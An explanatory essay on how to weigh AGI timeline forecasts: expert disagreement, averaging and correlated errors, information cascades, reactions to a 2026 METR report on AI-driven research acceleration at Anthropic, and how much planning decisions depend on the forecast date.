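Someone can be excellent at building AI and bad at predicting when AGI will arrive. Experts in other fields often have the same weakness. In the 1930s the economist Alfred Cowles studied the advice of 16 financial services and the forecasts in 24 financial publications, and found that an investor who followed them from 1928 to 1932 would have done slightly worse than the market average. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) says that experts are generally poor predictors in many areas and that AI is likely to be one of them, although their dates may still be informative when taken together.

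A commenter on the AI Impacts survey divided forecasting into two steps, identifying what AI still lacks and turning that into a number of years. Daily work on AI gives researchers plenty of practice at the first step and hardly any at the second. The large effect of the survey's wording might therefore come entirely from the second step, and the researchers' understanding of what is missing could be sound. Another commenter replied that the two skills are probably related, because you can't know how big a gap is without some idea of how long it would take to close.

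I'm inclined to agree with the first commenter about what to ask. If a researcher says that current methods can't learn from experience on the job, you can look into that claim and watch for changes. If she then estimates that AGI is 15 years away, her estimate may be no better than your own guess. An estimate of how long a trend will last may deserve more weight from Lifland, a full-time forecaster, than from a typical researcher, but the researcher may know better why a particular training method has stopped working.

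### When an equal disagrees

So far the speaker has known more than you do, but philosophers have mostly studied disagreement between **epistemic peers**, people who are equally likely to be right about a question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives a well-known example by David Christensen. Some friends split a restaurant bill, and two of them work out each person's share in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have been equally good at this in the past, and neither is tired or drunk. Christensen thinks each of them should now consider $43 and $45 about equally likely.

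This is the **equal weight view**. Under it, you can't dismiss a peer just because you disagree. You can conclude that she is wrong because she has had four glasses of wine, but not because you got $43. The opposite, **steadfast** view is that you can sometimes keep your belief. One argument for it is that you may have evidence you can't fully share, such as an intuition built up over years of work. The usual reply is that your peer has private evidence too, and you have no special reason to think yours is better. Thomas Kelly gave another argument in 2005, which is that if your peer formed her belief from the same evidence you have, counting her belief as well would count that evidence twice.

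Both views are harder to apply to AGI than to a restaurant bill. The friends know they are peers because they have split many bills and found out who was right, but nobody has a comparable record of forecasting AGI. The encyclopedia suggests that if you have no idea which of you is better placed, you should probably respond as you would to a peer, just as you would treat two people as equally heavy if you couldn't tell who weighed more.

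The equal weight view also doesn't specify how to average two estimates, and the method can make a large difference. When Abram Demski and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen began their debate, Demski gave superintelligence by about 2030 a 50% chance and Benson-Tilsen gave it about 1%. The ordinary average is about 25%. But if you multiply their odds and take the square root, which treats going from 1% to 2% as a big step, you get odds equivalent to a 9% chance.

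Averaging two estimates can give the wrong answer even when they agree. Suppose you and Omar both started at 30%, and each of you then found evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raised both estimates to 39%. If you both read the same article, 39% is still right. If you found separate evidence, the two ratios should be multiplied, which raises both estimates to 49%. So before you average your estimate with someone else's, it helps to ask what they have read.

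### Should you defer at all?

Supporters of deference think most people should lean heavily on experts, or on an average of many forecasts. They point out that nobody can work out everything alone, and that some people have spent thousands of hours on AGI timelines and have better information than you. Averages of many forecasts have often beaten clever individuals who thought they could do better. Beginners also find it hard to notice the mistakes in their own reasoning.

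Opponents reply that "defer to the experts" gives little guidance when the experts disagree by decades. You still have to choose which experts to follow, and that requires a judgement about AI forecasting. You might choose superforecasters because you think a general forecasting record matters most, or company leaders because you think inside information does. Some philosophers object to Goldman's criteria for a similar reason, arguing that applying them well takes expertise.

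In 2026, one person described trying to defer completely to forecasters. Unable to rank them, they had considered, only half joking, assigning each face of a die to a different forecaster, rolling it, and planning a career around the timeline that came up. They gave up on this because they thought people who copy blindly can't update when new evidence arrives, and because surveys and averages are only useful if the people in them think for themselves. But they didn't recommend forming a completely independent view either, which would mean ignoring every existing forecast, learning machine learning from scratch and building your own model.

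Simple arithmetic gives a reason to average the six forecasts rather than roll the die to pick one. Suppose the forecasters give AGI by 2030 chances of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if AGI arrives by then, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. If AGI arrives, the average forecast of 35% scores 0.42, while the die scores 0.45 on average. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.12 and 0.15. The average scores better either way, even though using it takes no more knowledge of AI than rolling the die. This supports the case for deferring, at least for people who can't tell which forecasters are more reliable.

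The two sides also argue about particular groups. In one online exchange, a participant said that superforecasters' views on AI should hardly change anyone's mind, because they had badly underestimated progress on benchmarks and the ones he had talked to didn't seem to know much about AI. Another agreed that their record counted against them but asked how much, and thought it was partly circular to reject people's conclusions because their arguments looked wrong to you. The rule from the restaurant helps a little here. It allows you to discount superforecasters for their poor benchmark forecasts, since that reason doesn't depend on what you think about AGI, but not for expecting AGI later than you do.

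Part of the dispute comes from confusing what is good for you with what is good for everyone else. Copying a well-chosen forecaster may well give you a better date than you could work out alone, even if mass copying destroys information. But your copied date adds nothing for anyone who already knows the original. Disagreement among experts shows that the question is hard, but it is hard for you too, so their disagreement is no reason to give your own view more weight.

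### A report that should move you a long way

People who have learned to distrust forecasts can easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss evidence because it comes from only one person or one report. Some very strong evidence comes from a single source.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good test. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR analysed internal data that Anthropic supplied over about 11 weeks and interviewed Anthropic employees. METR doesn't accept payment for such work, but AI companies give it access to their models. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled on well-specified tasks, and thought that much of the doubling came from AI itself.

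Suppose that before the report you gave a 15% chance to a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) by the end of 2027. You think METR had a 40% chance of finding something like this if a SAR is that close, and a 4% chance if it isn't. These invented figures give a ratio of 10, which should raise your estimate from 15% to 64%. If you go only to 20% because it is just one report, you are acting as if the ratio were about 1.4, which gives 11 weeks with a company's internal data slightly less weight than the casual speaker's remark.

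There are good reasons to give the report a ratio below 10. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it, and METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Suppose you think there is a one in five chance that the method would have produced the same finding just as often with a SAR still years away. The 4% then rises to about 11%, the ratio drops to 3.6, and your new estimate is 39%. A fairly small doubt about a report's reliability can greatly reduce its effect on your estimate, though 39% is still more than double where you started.

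Lifland and colleagues did a real version of this calculation. They applied Bayes' rule by taking the simulated futures from their existing model and keeping only those in which AI was already speeding up progress as much as they thought METR's report implied. In those futures, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The date became later when they also required the speed-up to have been small in May. Because their model had given such a large speed-up a very low probability, they also looked for faults in the model and compared the result with several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

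Tadepalli thinks people have changed their estimates too much. One of his arguments is that Anthropic may have greatly increased the computing power it uses for experiments, which would speed up progress even if AI were helping no more than before. He cites a model in which doubling this computing power relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If he is right, METR was more likely to find an acceleration even if a SAR is still far off, so the ratio is lower.

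He also argues that the report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether superintelligence would soon follow. Davidson (2026) partly disagrees in *Updates from METR report*. He thinks the report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research. He also thinks it is moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because it bears on how much improvements in AI speed up the work of improving AI further.

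The disagreement affects how much you should change your estimate for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that TED-AI arrives by the end of 2027 if a SAR does. If the report doesn't change that 30%, your estimate for TED-AI by the end of 2027 rises from 4.5% to about 12%, because a SAR is now more likely. If you agree with Davidson and raise the 30% to 40%, it rises to about 16%.

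## What follows when many forecasters change their dates together?

In the two weeks after METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November 2026, several well-known forecasters moved their dates earlier, and most of them gave that report as a reason. The more likely these forecasters are to all be wrong in the same way, the less each new announcement added to the evidence, even if it may have seemed to add a lot to anyone following the news.

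### Counting opinions that share mistakes

Suppose ten forecasters each give a date for AGI that is typically five years off. If their errors are unrelated, some dates will be too early and others too late, so averaging them will cancel much of the error. The average will typically be off by 5 ÷ √10 years, or about 1.6. If all ten relied on the same faulty chart, the average will be five years off, no more accurate than a single forecast.

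Most groups are somewhere in between. The correlation of two forecasters' errors, r, is 0 if knowing one person's mistake tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistake. For n equally good forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of independent opinions is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose each forecaster's average squared error is s². The squared error of the group's average is then s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n. For m independent forecasters, it would be s² ÷ m. Setting these two errors equal and solving for m gives the formula.

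| Average correlation (r) | Ten forecasters count as | A hundred count as | Typical error of ten forecasters' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1.6 years |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 2.2 years |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.5 years |

The effective number cannot exceed 1 ÷ r, however many people you ask. At a correlation of 0.3, adding 90 more forecasters of the same kind to the first ten raises it only from 2.7 to 3.3. Adding one person whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs would raise it to 3.7, if you gave that person's forecast the right weight.

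You can also use the effective number to update roughly on a group's forecasts. In the last section, the casual speaker's "by 2030" had a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and moved you from 30% to 39%. If ten such people all say "by 2030" and you treat them as independent, you multiply your odds by 1.5 ten times and reach 96%. With 2.7 effective opinions you reach 56%, and with 1.2 you reach only 41%.

Nobody can measure r for AGI dates, because nobody knows the errors yet. On shorter-term questions, it seems to be well above zero. Todd found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all underestimated AI over the same 18 months. A high correlation means that if a group's dates are wrong, they will probably be wrong in the same direction, but it doesn't mean that they are too early.

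### How a cascade starts

Forecasters' errors can be correlated because the forecasters read the same evidence or copy each other. An **information cascade** is an extreme case of copying, in which wide agreement is based on very little evidence, and it can happen even if everyone behaves sensibly.

Suppose several researchers have to say publicly, one after another, whether AGI will arrive before 2035. Each has a private hint that is right 70% of the time, and no other reason to prefer either answer. Each hears the earlier answers but not the hints behind them.

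The first researcher follows her hint. The second follows his too, since even if it disagrees with hers, the two balance. If both say "before 2035", the third researcher knows of two hints for that answer and has at most one against it, so she should say "before 2035" whatever her own hint was. The fourth realises that the third would have said this anyway, so he learns nothing from her answer. He and everyone after him are therefore in the same position as the third. They all say "before 2035", and nobody finds out what hints the others from the third onwards received.

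If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the third starts afresh. Once a pair agrees, everyone after them copies their answer. That pair is wrong 16% of the time (0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²)), so a line of 1,000 people can be almost unanimous and still have the same chance of being wrong. If they had all announced their hints, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

The cascade depends on people giving an answer without their reasons. If the third researcher had said "before 2035, but my own hint pointed the other way", the fourth could have taken that hint into account. AI forecasters often publish their reasons, so a pure cascade is unlikely among them, but a milder version could plausibly occur among people who only hear each other's dates.

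Cascades are also fragile. If a thousand people are all relying on the same two hints, one strong piece of evidence should change all their minds. So a sudden shift by a whole group could mean that people have started copying each other, or that new evidence has just made them stop.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Its small team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves. METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse data requests and redact anything that wasn't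 public.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions was distributed, it got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

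The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two explanations that METR considered. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They based this partly on evidence they couldn't publish.

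They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. They thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, but that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it by October 2026. That estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

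According to METR, Anthropic redacted so much of the key evidence because the details could help other AI developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, according to Bot Mutiny. An outside forecaster would most want to check these before deciding whether the acceleration will continue. If METR misjudged them, everyone who relied on the report is wrong in the same direction.

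Anthropic's managers seem to have reached similar conclusions. Brinsa writes that the private version of the company's August risk report put the speed-up at just below two, and that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. But both estimates drew on data from inside Anthropic, so they aren't independent measurements.

### The people who moved

The AI Futures Project had the most obvious reason to revise its dates. Lifland and colleagues calculated a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's figures. (Crediting AI with 80% of the extra 0.9 in the benchmark estimate gives about the same speed-up.) The project's most aggressive August model had given that less than a 4% chance, and it was also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. When the project moved its dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, it said the METR report had influenced it more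 than anything else.

They checked this date with several simple extrapolations, most of which pointed to somewhere between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One was based on the recent pace of progress, another on what staff say about how much AI helps them, and a third on Anthropic's published graph of how much of its research AI was doing. The calculations differ, but much of the data behind them comes from one company.

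Ajeya Cotra argued that the doubling was a bigger deal than it sounded. Her argument, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), has three steps:

1. AI gets better through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must have more than doubled their pace for overall progress to double. For example, if compute and methods used to contribute equally, methods must now improve three times as fast (1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1). Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
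2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. She assumes the two matter about equally, which means that progress grows with the square root of the researchers' work. Finding methods 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the amount of work needed to keep up the pace keeps rising. After several months of this, she estimates, AI must be speeding up researchers by about 10 times.

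She means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten days for every one that passes. Hiring ten times as many people would help much less, because they would get in each other's way. She wrote that if the acceleration causes further acceleration, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

The result depends heavily on the second step. If researchers' work accounted for two thirds of the contribution instead of half, it would only need to grow by a factor of about 3 to 5. Cotra says a figure well above or below 10 is plausible, but notes that hers fits the 12-fold speed-up from the polls of Anthropic's staff. That agreement is only mildly reassuring because the polls were loose evidence.

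Before the report existed, at least one forecaster had said what would change their mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, said that a fourfold speed-up across all of the employees' work would radically shorten the author's timelines, though the author thought it very unlikely that AI was already providing one. Someone who names a finding in advance and then changes their dates when it appears is probably not just following the crowd. In this case, though, Cotra calculated the fourfold speed-up, and METR did not measure it directly.

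Nikola Jurkovic, one of the two main forecasters behind the original *AI 2027* model, wrote on 13 November that the median date for superintelligence was perhaps early 2028 if nobody intervened to slow AI progress. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) relied on METR's report and on Ryan Greenblatt's comparison of it with *AI 2027*, in which a similar speed-up doesn't happen until about March 2027.

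Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at around 10%, and stressed that this was a personal view. Besides the METR report, Christiano's reasons included hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

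A day after that interview came out, the mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it had pushed him further towards shorter timelines, because Christiano is so well qualified that "his words carry considerable weight". That is a good reason for Häggström to change his all-things-considered view. But if you have already updated on METR's report and Christiano's interview, learning that Häggström changed his view should hardly affect your estimate.

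Dwarkesh Patel's change of forecast to superintelligence by 2030 adds more evidence. His main argument is that AI research produces results a computer can score, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. AI could therefore become very good at research while still being a bad video editor, and the research would then fix its other weaknesses.

Patel also helped pay for a study of how models had improved since 2019. It found that better training data had contributed more than better model designs. The data had improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and generating new examples. Automating AI researchers would have been less useful if progress had depended on experts in every field supplying the data. Neither this finding nor his main argument depends on METR's estimate being right.

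### The people who moved less

One sceptical explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. In the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the writer nostalgebraist points out that the best AI scores on the standard version of the index had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. That change came almost entirely from OpenAI. The scores of Anthropic's models didn't speed up by a similar amount until late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with the first change, since they weren't good enough in 2024. nostalgebraist suggests that the second could have had the same cause as the first, large-scale training in reasoning, which Anthropic would have taken up later.

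This would also help explain why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies, since OpenAI had sped up before the period METR was measuring. METR's view that AI caused most of the current acceleration counts against this explanation, but outsiders can't see all the evidence for that view. Anthropic's progress should continue at roughly its new speed if nostalgebraist is right, and keep getting faster if Cotra's worry about compounding is right.

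Other sceptics question what will follow from the acceleration. Cindy Wu, responding to Patel's argument on X, objected that most of the work of building AGI lies in turning vague goals into scores that AI can't cheat on. Ege Erdil's views are closer to Daniel Kokotajlo's than his 2040 median for full automation suggests. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 20% and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%, but according to Patel, the two agreed that these estimates weren't hugely different.

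### Why moving together was reasonable, and what it adds

METR's report surprised nearly everyone who had made a forecast, so careful forecasters working independently would also have moved their dates in the same direction. So many people moving at once is therefore poor evidence of a cascade, in which forecasters copy one another.

These forecasters weren't independent, though. Cotra works at METR, although she didn't work on the report or see the unredacted version. She thanked Greenblatt for help with her modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Kokotajlo and Lifland published their own revision four days later. Jurkovic had worked on *AI 2027* and used Greenblatt's comparison. If Greenblatt misread the report, several of the others may have made the same mistake.

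Discussing drafts also catches mistakes, so it can improve each person's forecast even if it makes the group's average worse. If the ten forecasters are typically five years off and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average is off by about 3.0 years. If discussion reduces their individual errors to four years but raises the correlation to 0.8, their average will be off by about 3.6 years.

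A listener can mistakenly count the report again each time someone reacts to it. In an example from the last section, you gave a SAR by the end of 2027 a 15% chance, then raised this to 39% because of the report, after allowing for doubts about its method. You then hear that the AI Futures Project, Cotra, Jurkovic and Häggström have all moved their dates earlier. If you treat them as four more independent speakers, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, you will reach 76%.

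You have learned that several capable people looked for a reason to dismiss the report and didn't find one. Perhaps they had a 90% chance of reacting this way if a SAR is that close and a 70% chance if it isn't. This gives a single ratio of about 1.3 for the whole group, which raises your estimate from 39% to 45%. The mathematical results and Patel's study can move it further if you hadn't already heard about them.

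Even that may be slightly too much, because the reactions you hear about aren't a fair sample. Someone whose timeline has just shrunk by years has good reason to write about it, while someone who read the report and kept the same date probably won't.

### Too much, or too late

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the revisions went in the right direction, though he complained that some forecasters had gone too far and others were months late. In his view, those who had gone too far now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nobody slowed down and there was still nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

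Mowshowitz asked the forecasters who changed their dates late what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to find, given what the company had been telling everyone. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that one Anthropic document had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier, and another at about 1.7 times. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz made only minor changes after the report because he had already made the major ones.

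The people who waited had reasonable grounds to discount Anthropic's statements, but not to ignore them altogether, since even a biased source can justify a small update. An AI company has obvious reasons to exaggerate how useful its AI is, and an earlier METR study of programmers had measured a much smaller benefit than Anthropic's staff reported. When METR examined the company's internal data and agreed with it, that new evidence justified a further change.

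A big revision is evidence, but not proof, that the earlier forecast was bad. Things that a good forecaster gives a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but they happen far more often to forecasters whose models are wrong. Suppose that in August you had thought there was a 10% chance that the AI Futures Project's model was badly wrong, and that a better model would have given a 1.7-fold speed-up a 40% chance rather than 4%. After seeing the speed-up, you should think it slightly more likely than not that the model was badly wrong (0.1 × 40% against 0.9 × 4%). The group also looked for a fault in its model, but reached no firm conclusion.

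The same person can make both mistakes that Mowshowitz described. If the evidence justified moving from 15% to 25% in September and to 39% in November, someone who stayed at 15% until November and then jumped to 60% updated too late and too far.

### Can you see a revision coming?

Mowshowitz's second complaint raises the question of whether a listener can predict which way a forecaster will move next. If the forecaster is well calibrated, the listener should not be able to, at least on average. Suppose Ines gives AGI by the end of 2030 a 30% chance, and thinks an important upcoming report has a 40% chance of raising her estimate to 45%. For her current estimate to make sense, the report must otherwise lower it to 20%, because 0.4 × 45% + 0.6 × 20% = 30%. If she expected her estimate to average 35% after reading the report, she should say 35% now.

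Her estimate can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. In this example she will probably lower it, but by less than she would raise it if the report went the other way.

Median dates behave differently, because they normally drift later when nothing happens. In the first section, Ines had a median of 2035 and gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If 2028 ends without AGI and she has learned nothing else, she has to remove those early dates from her distribution, and her median moves to the summer of 2038. She can predict today that her median will probably move later in this way. The 10% chance that AGI does arrive by then, at least seven years before her current median, balances that likely shift. So a forecaster whose date keeps slipping a little isn't necessarily making a mistake. A run of shortenings goes against the usual drift, so the forecaster has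 either had real news or made a mistake.

The size of a forecaster's changes can help to show whether they are over-updating or under-updating. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at 30% and keeps updating until the question is settled, the squares of all the changes should add up to 0.21 on average (0.3 × 0.7). If someone swings from 30% to 45% and back five times, the squares already add up to 0.225 (10 × 0.15²), even though the forecast has ended up where it started. That suggests over-updating. If someone climbs from 30% to 60% in 15 steps of two points, the squares add up to only 0.006. That suggests under-updating, because after the first few steps they could have guessed where they were heading. A single forecaster can show either pattern by luck, so the test works better over many questions.

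The AI Futures Project's record looks mixed. Eli Lifland's median for AGI moved almost 30 years earlier in several steps between 2021 and April 2025, which looks as if he repeatedly changed his mind by too little. Later that year, he and Kokotajlo both moved their dates further into the future. In April 2026 they moved them earlier again, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and the AI Futures Project has shortened its forecasts twice more since. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way a quarter of the time. These three revisions are therefore weak evidence that the group had been reacting too slowly, though the size of the November change is better evidence.

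None of this means the next revision will also shorten timelines. Todd's finding that most forecasters had been too slow is a reason to suspect it will, but by November they could all have learned from that record, and some may have overcorrected. Anyone who expects the AI Futures Project to move its dates earlier again in the spring has reason to use an earlier date than theirs now. When ten forecasters each shorten their timelines after the same three events, their revisions are much closer to three pieces of evidence than to thirty.

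## How much does a decision depend on the exact date?

Someone who changes plans with every revised forecast may never finish anything. Suppose a student reads *AI 2027* in April 2025 and leaves a PhD for a shorter project. In December the forecasters move their dates later, so she applies to go back. In April 2026 they move them earlier again, and she withdraws the application. She followed careful forecasts each time, but after a year she has neither a degree nor a finished project.

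Individual experts can change their minds even faster. Wiblin recalls that Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 but two months later called them "alien tools". The head of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, has described people who dropped projects that might do most of their good around 2029, then spent months looking for something faster and found something worse. They seemed to think that work counts only if it is finished by the median forecast date for AGI, although AGI is as likely to arrive after that date as before it, and many projects do some good before they are finished.

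A plan can also fail because it only works if AGI arrives at a particular time. Someone who spends all their savings by 2028 because they expect AGI in 2027 will be in trouble if it arrives in 2032. So will someone who ignores AI until 2035 if they needed those years to prepare.

### Planning for the whole range

Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that everyone should spread their probability over many years. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone confident in a narrow range must think that most of those who disagree are very unlikely to be right. Well-informed people also usually have wide distributions themselves. Ord forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the speed of scientific progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

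He illustrates this by dividing Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into US presidential terms: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that, and 24% for all later terms. A plan that works only in the next term, the most likely one, would fail almost two times in three.

Ord expects government ministers to misuse this uncertainty in two ways. Some will pick whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Others will wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen too late for them to do much. He wants governments to prepare more for early AGI than its probability alone would justify, because they will be least ready if it comes early.

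But Ord thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field or training students. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have much influence. He now gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he accepts that a five-year project might lose as much as half its value this way, but it would still be the better choice if it could otherwise do ten times as much good as the alternative.

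Slow projects also have to suit a different world. By 2035 there may be new leading AI companies and a much stronger Chinese chip industry, so Ord is wary of plans that depend on today's companies and politicians. Some decisions depend entirely on the date. He told Wiblin (2026) that building a European alternative to American AI is pointless if timelines are two years, but could be the most important thing to do if they are ten. Ord thinks people can specialise in one period, as long as somebody is working on each plausible one.

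Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of this in a reply, but thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. Fewer people are working on the problem now, it is easier to prepare for a world that resembles today's, and he thinks the danger is greater if AI comes soon. He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. If he is right, Ord's 80% overstates the value of the book, because help matters most in the one case in five that the book misses.

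Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, suggests that the best date to prepare for depends on who is preparing and what they want to achieve. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 rather than 2027, mainly because a small group would be less likely to seize power. People who can start work immediately may still do more good by preparing for 2027, since they might reduce the risk of a takeover by enough extra in that case to outweigh the difference. Funders probably do more good by preparing for later dates, when more projects will be able to use large sums. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, Forethought favours preparing for AI that is more than ten years away.

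In another reply to Ord, a commenter said he should have narrowed his range, at least to something like Eli Lifland's. Lifland's range is still decades wide, so this would narrow Ord's less than it sounds. The same commenter thought people had to win over politicians whatever the date, which is a reason not to worry much about narrowing the range.

### Is it worth arguing about the date?

Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, thinks timelines research was most useful when it moved people's estimates from a negligible probability to a substantial one. He thinks it is useful to distinguish a 1% chance of AGI by 2050 from a chance of 10% or more. He cares much less whether the chance is one third or two thirds, and even less whether a forecaster gives 15% by 2030 and 50% by 2050, or 30% and 80% for the same years. In his view, a 10% chance is already enough to make AGI safety a top priority.

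One reader asked Bensinger about the difference between a median of 2050 and a median of 2027. This is a good question because published forecasts differ by that much, and his examples are all smaller disagreements.

In 2022, an AI policy researcher at OpenAI made a broader case against timelines work. He argued that better safety testing, competent regulators and cooperation between companies are worth having whenever AGI arrives, and that one more survey is unlikely to persuade people who still don't take AGI seriously. He and his colleagues had correctly predicted, with confidence, that AI would get much better at language and images between 2020 and 2022, but this hadn't helped them prepare very much. They still had to study each system as it appeared, and they couldn't have foreseen some of the risks.

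Many of the objections concern money. Suppose an expensive safety measure is useful only if AGI arrives within ten years. Doubling the probability that it arrives by then doubles the amount worth spending on the measure. Dates also affect projects that have nothing to do with AI. One researcher complained that funders had refused to support genetic work on raising human intelligence because AGI was coming too soon. If that work needs 20 years and has no value once AGI arrives, it keeps 10% of its expected value when AGI has a 90% chance of arriving first, and 60% when the chance is 40%. Funders could easily support the work in one case and reject it in the other.

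Both sides can be right, because it matters how much beliefs about the date change. In one model of how to spread spending on AI safety, a funder went from being almost certain of a forecast with a median around 2039 to being almost certain of one with a median around 2027. Changing the spending plan to match improved the result by about 40%. When the funder's probability for the 2027 forecast moved by less than ten percentage points, changing the plan brought almost no improvement.

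### Two projects and a four-year revision

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a charity can afford one of two projects. It can train civil servants in AI policy, which becomes useful after two years and is then worth 10 points, or it can found a research institute, which becomes useful after eight years and is then worth 20 points. Either project is worth nothing if AGI arrives before it becomes useful.

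The charity's first forecast has a median of 2030, with a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 70% chance by the end of 2034. The training therefore has a 75% chance of being worthwhile, and the institute has a 30% chance. The charity then moves its median to 2034, with a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2034. This raises the training's chance of being worthwhile to 90% and the institute's to 50%.

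The table gives the expected value of each project, and repeats the calculation for a less valuable institute and a more valuable one:

| Institute's payoff | Median 2030 | Median 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | Training 7.5, institute 4.5 | Training 9, institute 7.5 |
| 20 points | Training 7.5, institute 6 | Training 9, institute 10 |
| 40 points | Training 7.5, institute 12 | Training 9, institute 20 |

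The four-year shift changes the choice only in the middle row. To be the better choice, the institute has to be worth at least 2.5 times as much as the training if the median is 2030 (75% ÷ 30%), and at least 1.8 times as much if the median is 2034 (90% ÷ 50%). If the charity puts the ratio below 1.8 or above 2.5, it can ignore the shift.

Even inside the band, a mistake does fairly little harm. If the charity plans with one of these forecasts and the other is right, it loses at most 28% of the value it could have had. It could lose more by starting the institute, giving it up after three years when the median moves earlier, and only then beginning the training.

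The choice is stable because the probabilities are spread over many years. If the charity had been nearly sure AGI would arrive around 2030, with a 2% chance by the end of 2028 and 98% by the end of 2034, the institute would have to be worth 49 times as much as the training. If the charity then became equally sure of a date around 2034, the institute would have to be worth only about twice as much. The same four-year shift would therefore change the choice for any institute worth between 2 and 49 times as much as the training. People who treat a median as a firm date will therefore greatly overestimate how many of their decisions depend on the latest revision.

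Greenblatt's argument can matter more than the four-year revision to the median. Suppose trained civil servants do twice as much good if AGI arrives between 2029 and 2034, when few other people are prepared. With a median of 2030, the training is now worth 12 points (10 × (2 × 45% + 30%)), and the institute has to be worth four times its normal 10 points to match it. Doubling the good that civil servants do in those years therefore raises the threshold from 2.5 to 4, while the revision lowered it from 2.5 to 1.8.

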